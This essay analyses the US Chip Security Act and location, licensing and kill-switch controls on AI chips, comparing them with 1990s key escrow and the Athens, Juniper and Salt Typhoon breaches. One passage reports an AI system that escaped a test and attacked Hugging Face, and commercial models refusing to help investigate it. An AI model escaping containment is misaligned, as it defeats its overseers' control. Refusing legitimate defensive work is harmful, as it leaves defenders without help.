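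The bill has become slower and weaker since Huizenga introduced it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the March 2026 committee text with the original and found that the main deadline had grown from 180 days to a year. The bill once obliged Commerce to require the stronger mechanisms it judged appropriate, but now only allows it to. Rehman, who has no legal background, assumes that industry pressure explains the changes. The March text also required the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location nobody could confirm, while the June text says only that the rule "may include" one. Rehman also objects that the inspections are only "periodic", which could give a dishonest owner time to hide the evidence.

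Supporters and critics disagree about whether the Act could lead to a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the bill's protection when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause states that nothing in the Act may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Act also may not be read as requiring location checks that need physical changes to hardware. So the Act doesn't require a disabling mechanism, but it doesn't explicitly ban one. The later studies would cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and Commerce could then require stronger mechanisms. A chip maker could argue that the clause rules out a disabling mechanism at that stage too, and a court might agree, but the text doesn't settle the question.

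The bill gives more weight to foreign competition than Clinton's 1996 encryption order did. The Commerce Department would have to assess foreign chips every year. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and a few other conditions held, including a sufficient volume of foreign chips not covered by the rules. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and the figures behind the decision.

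### From a House bill to the defence bill

The House bill dates from 15 May 2025, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. That year Huizenga also drafted an amendment to attach the bill to another one. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0. Its supporters cited criminal charges that month over chip smuggling and a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

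In May the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that running the scheme would take ten more government employees and cost the government $12 million through 2031, excluding what chip makers and their customers would spend. The office also expected Commerce to refuse more export licences as a result.

Congress approves a defence bill every year, so smaller measures are often attached to it. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill the House passed in 2026 lacked chip-export provisions comparable to those in a Senate proposal. Supporters therefore tried to add such provisions while the two chambers negotiated a final text. A scandal at Nvidia helped them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned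 in November after admitting an affair with a former data-centre executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied its members, and lawmakers of both parties pushed harder for limits on chip exports.

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other China measures in the final defence bill. The reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and her sources said the texts had changed little. Congress still had to release the final bill and vote on it, and the wording could differ from the June version. If the bill became law in December with the June deadlines unchanged, exporters would need a mechanism by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be required until late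 2030.

### The industry's position and Fleet Intelligence

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff working with him on technical questions had responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledged that Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

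Both statements could be partly true. Timed signals were new and had not been tested on hundreds of thousands of chips. But "infeasible" is hard to reconcile with a bill that would accept inspections and inventories, or with the engineers' general view that the software method is close to ready.

Nvidia's own product, Fleet Intelligence, weakens the association's claim further. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026 as a free tool that data-centre operators could choose to install. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on each server that collects data about the chips, without changing any settings, and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The program is open source, so customers can read its code. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to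 confirm that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location partly from communication delay.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would show where their chips were when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau carried out an audit, and Nvidia would also make physical checks after delivery. Nvidia had published its essay against backdoors and kill switches less than 16 months earlier. The two positions are compatible if Fleet Intelligence only reports and can't disable a chip, though some foreign customers may not find the distinction reassuring.

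The new requirement is not yet strong evidence that tracking works. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no stated penalty for refusing. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, but a leading AI developer may use more than that to train one model. The tool also depends on software running on the customer's own servers, which makes it less reliable when the customer is a smuggler. A chip that stays in its approved location can still serve a Chinese company over the internet, so Commerce issued separate rules on remote access in November.

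### Counterparts in the 1990s

The Chip Security Act is closer to the key-recovery bargain of 1996 than to Clipper, which opponents usually compare with chip controls. Clipper was voluntary, while the 1996 bargain and the Act both put a new condition on a permission that exporters already needed. A company that refused the 1996 terms could still export 40-bit products, and a chip maker that refused to provide a security mechanism could still sell abroad any chips too weak to be on the control list. The Congressional Budget Office treats the Act's requirement as one more condition on a licence that exporters already need and are not entitled to.

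The benefits to exporters differ. The 1996 offer gave them two years of easier exports in return for a promise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) raised the possibility of "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to friendly countries. The June 2026 text only asks Commerce to include any such recommendations in its report, so chip makers would take on the duty before knowing whether they would get the benefit.

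The burden on the buyer differs too, since key recovery would have let someone else read a customer's messages, while a location check tells someone else where the customer's chips are. Foreign buyers may dislike both, but a bank has much more to lose from key recovery. Operating licences would give an outsider power over the buyer's business that no 1990s measure included.

| Measure today | Closest 1990s counterpart | Main difference |
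|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The munitions licence, which named the product and the customer | Officials checked the licence before the sale, while signals can check the chip for years afterwards |
| Attestation | The serial number and checksum in Clipper's access field | The chip proves its identity with a secret that nobody else needs to hold, and nobody gets access to messages |
| Metering | Limits on key length, which also used a number to separate permitted from restricted products | Key length was a fixed feature of the product, while a meter measures what the owner does with it |
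| Operating licence or kill switch | Clipper's escrowed unit keys | Escrow agents could help police listen to a phone but could not turn it off |
| Inspections and inventories | No close counterpart | Officials can count chips in a building but could not count copies of a program |
| Chip Security Act | The 1996 key-recovery bargain | Exporters got a definite benefit in 1996, while the Act offers only a possible one |
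| Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool | The Clipper phone, which customers were free to ignore | The tool reports on hardware and does not open communications |
| Fleet Intelligence as a requirement | AT&T's agreement to put Clipper in its secure phone | AT&T also sold phones without escrow, while Nvidia has announced no exemption for foreign neoclouds |

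## Does a built-in control make the device less safe?

Location checks and operating licences might work exactly as their designers intend and still leave the chips' owners worse off, if criminals or foreign spies learned to use them too. The argument that this would happen goes like this:

1. A control that serves a regulator needs a path into the chip, or a hold over it, that the owner can't close.
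2. Someone has to keep the secrets that operate the control. One theft could affect a great many chips, so those secrets attract skilled attackers.
3. If the control has a flaw, the maker will struggle to repair it, because nobody can download new silicon.
4. The control therefore endangers lawful users more than it hinders its targets.

The conclusion depends on how the danger to lawful users compares with the hindrance to smugglers, but the premises cover only the danger. Even if a critic proved every premise, they would still have to show that the hindrance is small.

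In its August 2025 essay, Nvidia called backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It described a hardwired kill switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia cited Clipper as its historical evidence, saying that the chip created a central weakness, damaged users' confidence, and had flaws that could have let malicious people tamper with the software.

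Only the point about confidence has much support. The flaw Matt Blaze found let users escape a wiretap but did not help anyone read or alter their messages. The escrowed keys were a central weakness, but there is no public record of anyone stealing them, and they would have been worth little to a thief because only thousands of phones were sold.

The essay also treats backdoors and kill switches as much the same thing. Taipei Times (2025), reporting on the essay, defined a backdoor as a hidden way around a device's normal security. A location check that Congress publicly requires isn't hidden, and neither is a licence that the customer has to renew. *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the bill then before Congress would have required location verification but not kill switches, though some policy experts feared that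 tracking would lead to more intrusive controls. Nvidia was arguing against the most dangerous control that a location rule might lead to.

Nvidia had money at stake. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the company made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China in the three months to October 2026, even though it had told investors not to expect revenue there. Nvidia approves of monitoring software that customers knowingly agree to use. Its own tracking tool met that standard until November 2026, when the company made it compulsory for some foreign cloud providers.

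### The expert reports of 1997 and 2015

The technical case against built-in access is older and more careful than Nvidia's version. Eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, made it in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), after the government had moved from Clipper to key recovery. They considered any scheme that would let the authorities read encrypted messages quickly and without telling the owner. They argued that these requirements created the risk, so it hardly mattered whether one agency or thousands of companies held the keys.

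Recovery agents have to guard the secrets closely but also be able to reach them quickly. Commerce Department rules gave an agent two hours to answer a request, at any time of day. In that time the agent would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order and its dates, recover the right key, deliver it securely and record what it had done. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might make such requests. Anyone who stole one officer's signature key could forge requests for many other people's keys.

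Splitting each key between two agents, as Clipper did, makes keys harder to steal but at least doubles the agents' costs. Someone still has to join the halves quickly, and the place where that happens gives attackers another target.

The need for secrecy removes what the researchers considered the first line of defence, an owner who notices that something is wrong. Key recovery also leaves old communications open to decryption. Two phones can agree on a key for one call and destroy it when the call ends, so that nobody can decrypt a recording later, a property called forward secrecy. Recovery requires the key, or some way of rebuilding it, to survive, so someone who steals it years later can decrypt the recording.

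Abelson and colleagues added that the designers of escrow systems would make mistakes. They noted that researchers had found several failures in Clipper's standard, and attributed them to the difficulty of the problem because the NSA was probably as skilled as anyone at designing such systems.

These conclusions came from reasoning about designs, since nobody had run key recovery on a large scale and there were no break-ins to count. Several of the researchers had publicly opposed escrow, but the report did not endorse or condemn any particular bill or product. Its argument is convincing for systems that meet the police's requirements, but it does not cover other systems.

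When police forces and the FBI again asked for access to encrypted messages in the 2010s, the same eleven people and four others responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They pointed out that the police had found better ways to get data after the 1990s plans collapsed. Because the authors overlap, the 2015 report can't count as independent confirmation of the earlier one. The group's practical advice does apply to chips. They wanted officials to produce a concrete technical proposal and answer a detailed list of questions before anyone took the demand for access seriously, according to an extract published under the same title by Statewatch, a European civil liberties group. Timed location signals come much closer to meeting that standard than operating licences do.

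### Athens, Juniper and Salt Typhoon

By 2015 there were also real break-ins to examine. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone put rogue software into the switches that connected calls for Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile network. The software sent copies of calls to a set of hidden phones until the following March. The targets were about 100 people, including the prime minister, his wife, several ministers and an employee of the US embassy.

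Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, used testimony to the Greek parliament to work out how the wiretapping was done. The Swedish company Ericsson made the switches and offered phone companies two wiretapping programs. One copied the calls. The other let staff enter each court order and kept records that an auditor could compare with the taps running. Vodafone had never bought the second program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 had installed the first one anyway. The intruders altered 29 of the switch's roughly 1,760 blocks of code so they could start the copying directly. They kept their list of numbers in a part of memory that the rest of the switch's software did not track. Nobody noticed until text messages began to fail in January 2005.

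The intruders already controlled the switches when they used the lawful wiretap function, and investigators never learned whether the intruders had broken in from outside or had help from an employee. The function gave them a working wiretap that they only had to turn on. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal account saying that activating the function officially would have cost millions of dollars in extra hardware, software and passwords, a cost the intruders avoided.

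The Vodafone case should worry anyone who proposes to build a disabling function into AI chips and leave it off, because the intruders used a dormant function that Vodafone had not bought and probably never thought about. Spinellis later noted that Blaze took the affair as proof that wiretap interfaces invite abuse, while Steven Bellovin, Blaze's co-author on the 1997 paper, also stressed logging and procedure. Vodafone did badly on both, since it mishandled important log files and deleted the rogue software at once, which probably warned the intruders.

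The second case involves Juniper Networks, an American company whose devices encrypt traffic between offices. In 2008 Juniper began using Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA, to help make its encryption keys. Dual EC relies on a public constant called Q. Anyone who knows a secret number tied to Q can use one output of the generator to predict all the later ones, including the numbers that become keys. Calculating the secret number from Q is infeasible, but whoever chooses Q can choose it in a way that lets them know the secret. Juniper's devices openly sent 30 of the 32 bytes an attacker needed, which left 65,536 possibilities to try.

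In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different value, which stayed in Juniper's official releases until the company discovered it in December 2015. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* describes the original design as in effect an exceptional access system, one that lets a chosen party read encrypted data, and changing Q gave the intruder that access. The researchers confirmed that the attack worked by buying a Juniper device, installing their own Q and decrypting their test connections.

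The Juniper case best supports Nvidia's argument, because Dual EC gave the intruder a way into customers' traffic, though not into Juniper's source code. The intruder only had to replace a few numbers, and no test of the device's output could have revealed the change. Adding such a weakness to a product without one would have taken much larger changes, which a developer might have spotted.

The comparison has two limits. First, no law made Juniper adopt Dual EC, and Juniper has not explained how it picked its first Q, so outsiders don't know whether anyone ever held the matching secret. Second, a person who can edit the source code has other ways to do serious harm. By April 2013, someone had also added a hidden administrator password to the same software. The password had nothing to do with exceptional access, and it gave anyone who knew it complete control of the device.

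Salt Typhoon is the only one of the three cases in which a law required the access function. Since 1994, American phone companies have had to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. In 2024, investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had entered phone networks in the United States and abroad. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported that the group had breached about 80 providers and accessed the communications of about 150 people. The hackers also got records of who was calling whom, mostly for people around Washington, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). At several American companies, they reached the systems that hold wiretap requests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).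 A foreign spy agency could use those requests to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

A senior FBI official said that the wiretap systems hacked by Salt Typhoon were one target among several and "not necessarily the initial entry vector" in all cases, although critics often describe the hackers as getting in through those systems. At two companies, the hackers were exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap equipment. They also exploited weaknesses in Cisco routers, which have no special connection with wiretaps. The official's statement doesn't rule out that the hackers entered through the wiretap system at some company, but nobody has publicly identified one. The FBI, which had once promoted Clipper, responded to the hack by advising Americans to use messaging that only the sender and receiver can decrypt, according to EPIC, the privacy group that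 had opposed the chip.

A 2026 intrusion is closer to a theft from an escrow agent, because this time the government held the data. In March, Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026) reported in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* that someone had got into a system the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and surveillance warrants. The system held records of suspects' calls and internet activity, though not the content, along with personal details of people under investigation. The FBI classed the breach as a "major incident". According to *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026), the intruders came in through an outside vendor, and news reports citing officials named China as the suspect. The FBI has not made clear how much they took.

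So the intruders mostly got in the usual ways, through routers, suppliers, source code or perhaps an employee. Once they were inside, the access function helped them because it had already done part of their work or gathered what they wanted in one place. This supports the claim that a built-in control can make a break-in much more damaging, which is narrower than Nvidia's claim. The cases don't show how often this happens, since nobody has counted the wiretap systems that intruders left alone or stole from without being caught. All of the cases also involved people's communications, which most chip controls don't access.

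### What a thief would gain

In 1997, Abelson and colleagues drew a distinction that is useful for AI chips. They compared a key recovery agent with a certification authority, a company that confirms who owns a public key so that strangers can trust it. A thief who steals the certification authority's secret can forge certificates and pose as someone else, which is serious, but does not get the customers' secrets, because the authority never had them. A thief who robs a recovery agent may be able to read every customer's messages.

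Location checks and operating licences are on the certification side of this line, because they rely on signatures.

| Stolen secret | What the thief gains | What the thief still can't do with it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's escrow database, with both halves of each unit key | Can decrypt any call from those phones that he can intercept or has already recorded | Switch off a phone | Replace every chip |
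| One AI chip's location-signing key | Can make another device answer in the chip's place and so hide that the chip has moved | Read the chip's data or stop it | Stop accepting that one key |
| The licence-signing key | Can write valid licences, so smuggled chips keep running | Read anyone's data or cancel a licence already issued | Change the public key in every chip, if the design allows it |
| The maker's firmware-signing key | Can produce altered firmware that chips accept as genuine, and might use it to copy data, fake reports or disable chips he can reach | Install it without some access to the chip | Make every chip reject the old key, if the design allows it |

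A stolen location key mainly hurts the regulator, while the chip's lawful owner loses little. The theft of one key reveals nothing about any other chip, whereas all compatible Clipper chips shared a family key, so opening one could expose a secret that the rest relied on. The server that sends the timed signals would also build up a record of roughly where each chip is, which a foreign spy might want. But large data centres are hard to hide, and their addresses are much less sensitive than their customers' files.

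A stolen licence key is harder to deal with. The theft helps smugglers without harming honest owners, but the repair could harm them. Chips check licences against a public key that nobody can alter, so the premise that silicon is hard to repair is right here. Once a thief has the matching private key, the provider can keep using it, which makes the control worthless, or abandon it, which leaves honest owners unable to replace their chips' licences when those run out. A factory could avoid this by storing several spare public keys on each chip in advance, but someone would then have to guard several private keys.

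The claim that chip flaws are permanent is weaker when applied to chips in general. Nvidia's essay praises the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in ordinary processors that became public in 2018. Those flaws were in the silicon, but companies contained them largely with software updates that slowed some machines down. Whether a chip flaw is permanent depends on how much of the faulty part software can work around.

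Chip controls also avoid much of the risk of key recovery. Nobody has to act in secret, so the owner can watch for trouble. Licences don't have to be ready within two hours of a police request, so the provider could sign them in batches on a machine with no internet connection. If ten million chips each renewed once a month, the provider would need to sign about four licences a second, which one ordinary computer could do. Deciding which chips qualify for a licence would take much more work than signing.

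The firmware key deserves the most worry. Today's AI chips check the maker's signature on their firmware, so Nvidia's customers already depend on the company to protect its signing key, whether or not Congress passes a law. An attacker could also do damage without stealing the key. The Juniper intruder changed the source code, and the company sent out the altered version as an official release.

### Chips that keep running and chips that stop

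A control fails open if the device keeps working when the control breaks, and fails closed if the device stops. An electric lock that releases the door in a power cut fails open.

Location checks, attestation and metering fail open if they only report. If the regulator's server goes down, the chips keep computing, and the regulator temporarily can't monitor them. A cap on how fast chips exchange data would normally stay at its last setting. An ordinary remote kill switch also fails open when the connection breaks, but it is very dangerous if a thief can send the stop order, because he could shut down chips worldwide whenever he chose.

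An operating licence fails closed, meaning the chip slows down or stops when its allowance runs out. An attacker can therefore stop such chips without stealing the signing key, by keeping the provider from issuing licences. Wrecking the provider's computers and its backup copies of the key, for example, would do this.

Longer licences protect honest owners better during an outage, but they also help smugglers. Suppose 100,000 chips each hold a licence for 30 days of work, with renewal dates spread evenly. If the provider goes offline, about 3,300 chips stop each day, and half have stopped after 15 days. With one-year licences, only about 270 would stop each day, which gives the provider time to recover. But a smuggler who bought a chip with a fresh licence could then run it for a year.

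Nvidia's best point is that a chip could stop working when somebody else's system fails, but Clipper, the precedent it chose, didn't carry that risk. If the escrow agents' facilities had been destroyed, every Clipper phone would have kept working, and the only loss would have been the police's ability to decrypt calls. An operating licence is much less intrusive than key escrow, but it could interrupt a business much more easily.

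### The supporters' replies

The simplest reply is to limit controls to data centres. Nvidia's essay lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its processors, and nobody wants a hospital's scanner to depend on a licence server. In August 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that the proposed rules would cover even some high-end consumer graphics chips. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act covered only data-centre chips abroad, so most of Nvidia's examples no longer apply to it. Data centres also have professional staff who can monitor a control, as Vodafone should have done. But hospitals and banks rent computing from data centres too, so a licence failure there could still affect them.

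Another reply is to publish the design. Clipper needed a secret cipher, but a signature scheme doesn't. Outsiders, including foreign governments, could inspect everything except the private keys and look for hidden functions themselves. That would address much of the distrust that caused Clipper to fail.

Inspection has limits, though. An accredited laboratory certified Juniper's software without noticing that a protective step in the random number generator never ran. Several experienced researchers also missed the bug at first, even though they knew the routine probably contained one. Even when a chip's design is published, few buyers can open a processor to check that their chips match it.

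The control could also go into separate hardware, such as a small module on the server board that responds to location signals and can't read the accelerator's memory. A flaw in the module would then expose very little, and the owner could replace it without throwing away an expensive chip. But an owner who can replace the module can also remove it. The designer can prevent that by making the accelerator unable to work without its module, but then a fault in the module stops the machine. For simple location checks, a regulator could accept that some owners will remove the module, and send an inspector when a chip doesn't respond.

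CNAS suggests using licences to make owners keep their chips up to date, so that the maker can patch flaws in the control remotely. This would help with the repair problem, and careless owners would probably end up with safer chips, but owners could no longer refuse an update. A cautious customer can now wait a few weeks to see whether a new version causes trouble, although waiting would not have exposed a change as well hidden as the one at Juniper. If updates were compulsory, anyone who gained control of the maker's release process could reach every licensed chip within one renewal period.

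CNAS concedes that commercial mechanisms are not usually built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and that rushed designs could force a choice between security and usability. It recommends using location verification now and doing more research on mechanisms for higher-stakes uses. That order fits the evidence on safety, because a check that only reports location gives a thief little new to steal and doesn't disable the chip if it fails.

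## Can the control reach the people it is aimed at?

A control that does honest owners no harm is still pointless if smugglers, criminals and hostile governments can get around it. Coin Center draws this lesson from Clipper in a July 2026 essay, arguing that strong encryption already existed outside the government's scheme and would have kept spreading. It calls safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire", and its AI example is Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, after commercial models refused to help it investigate an attack. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so the attack data and the compromised passwords never left the company.

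This is good evidence against refusals that a company builds into a model it rents out, but much weaker evidence about chips. Hugging Face replaced the restricted product with a file that anyone could download, which is impossible with a chip. The attacker doesn't fit the argument well either, because it was an American company's own system that had escaped from a test, not a criminal who had gone looking for an unrestricted model.

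To work against limits on AI chips, the argument needs four steps:

1. Chips without the limit are available from someone else.
2. The people the limit is aimed at will get those chips.
3. The limit therefore binds only buyers who obey the law.
4. Foreign buyers also have a choice, and they will leave American suppliers.

By the end of the 1990s, people could get encryption from foreign suppliers, and a survey counted 805 foreign products. Whether the same is true of AI chips depends on who owns the factories.

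### Who makes the chips

Anyone with a copy of PGP could make as many more as they liked for free. Designing one leading AI chip, by contrast, costs more than $500 million, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the design is useless without a factory that can make the chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips in 2023.

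The main alternative to American designs is Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and in China it seems to have nearly caught up. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, 34 per cent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

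But those figures count chips without adjusting for the weaker performance of Huawei's, and they leave out the rest of the world, where Nvidia sells most of its output. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each and finds that Huawei would produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. It summarises a longer report by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, which attributes the gap to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, claims that its chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, but according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* he also concedes that the company can't make enough for Chinese customers and has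 no plans to expand abroad.

Nvidia has other large competitors. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself, in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. But Google and Broadcom are also American companies, so a buyer who went to them to avoid an American limit would probably meet the same one. A government that wants hundreds of thousands of first-rate chips has no unrestricted supplier, so the first step of the argument fails for that kind of buyer.

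### Smuggling

The people a limit targets can still try to get American chips illegally, and many have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount smuggled in "H100-equivalents", the computing power of one H100. Allegations in indictments and news reports added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, then combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each one sold. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's.

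The range is wide because the result depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers assumed that investigators and reporters find between 10 and 80 per cent of it. They based the middle of that range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect.

Other evidence gives higher and lower figures. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, assuming that the figure counts only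 the chips' own power. If the figure also includes cooling and the rest of the servers, the number of chips would be lower.

Documented transactions add up to much less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace chips to universities and through neighbouring countries. The transactions it identified on the regional routes came to $13.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The larger figures all rest on inference or on allegations that courts have mostly not tested.

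The smuggling shows that the existing licence rules leak badly. It also counts against the second step of the argument, because the smugglers' customers are not choosing the unrestricted alternative. Black-market buyers can pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for Nvidia chips even though Huawei's are sold legally in the same country, whereas nobody in the 1990s had a reason to smuggle Clipper phones. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, reports that the researcher Will DePue examined the weights of leading Chinese open models and found signs that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which the US bans from export to China. He could not tell where those chips were, and some Chinese companies use Blackwells legally in other countries.

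A limit inside the chip might also catch some of the tricks used to get around paper rules. In the largest American case, prosecutors say that people linked to the server maker Super Micro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed many of them on to China. The accused allegedly showed auditors dummy servers bearing identification labels taken from the real ones. Dummy servers can't sign a challenge with a chip's private key, so a location check would probably have exposed them.

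The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips, is less clear. It had bought at least 136,000 of them by November 2025. Nvidia audited its sites and could not find about 50,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Commerce Department's investigation began in 2024, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), and two years later officials had still not publicly established where the chips were. Signed replies from the chips could have narrowed that dispute in days.

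A smuggler can respond by keeping the chips disconnected. The regulator would then know which chips were missing, but the chips would still work in China. Only an operating licence would stop them, and the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled do not have that function.

### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can use them over the internet. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), points out that Nvidia chips can sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A location check can't stop Chinese companies from using rented chips, because those chips are where their owners say they are.

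The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply or use advanced chips in any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. Three of its details matter most for evasion:

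- The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between linked buildings.
- The rule covers a change of use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company.

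The limit is low compared with what the largest models need. At 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips would have to run constantly for about five months to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier also needs a licence if someone will use the chips to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries.

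Operators already serving such customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The rule could fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The department had also supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests it doubted that it already had it. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, said that the Treasury and the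 National Security Council had written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

The rule mainly relies on data centres checking who their customers are and who owns those customers. A Chinese company could hide behind an intermediary, as smugglers' customers already do. An operating licence might strengthen the rule, since the government could refuse to renew the licences for an operator's chips if it caught the operator breaking the rule.

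### Models that spread after training

Open weights bring back the conditions of the 1990s, because copies cost almost nothing and a criminal needs only enough hardware to run the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that anyone can retrain a published model to remove its restraints, so its maker can't prevent misuse. The post estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones.

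If that gap holds, controlling access to closed models delays criminals from getting a capability by about half a year. Limiting chip sales could delay them longer, but only by slowing the companies that publish open models. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and DePue's evidence suggests that their developers still depend on Nvidia. But limiting chip sales can't withdraw a model that a developer has already published.

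Training also gets cheaper. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an article from a British think tank, argues that better algorithms have made chips a poor chokepoint, citing DeepSeek, which released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. DeepSeek is a less clear-cut example than this suggests. According to CSIS, it used a mixture of chips bought before the ban, permitted imports and smuggled hardware. Better algorithms also help companies that have plenty of chips. They let a restricted developer reach last year's standard sooner, but don't obviously let it overtake rivals who use the same methods on far more hardware.

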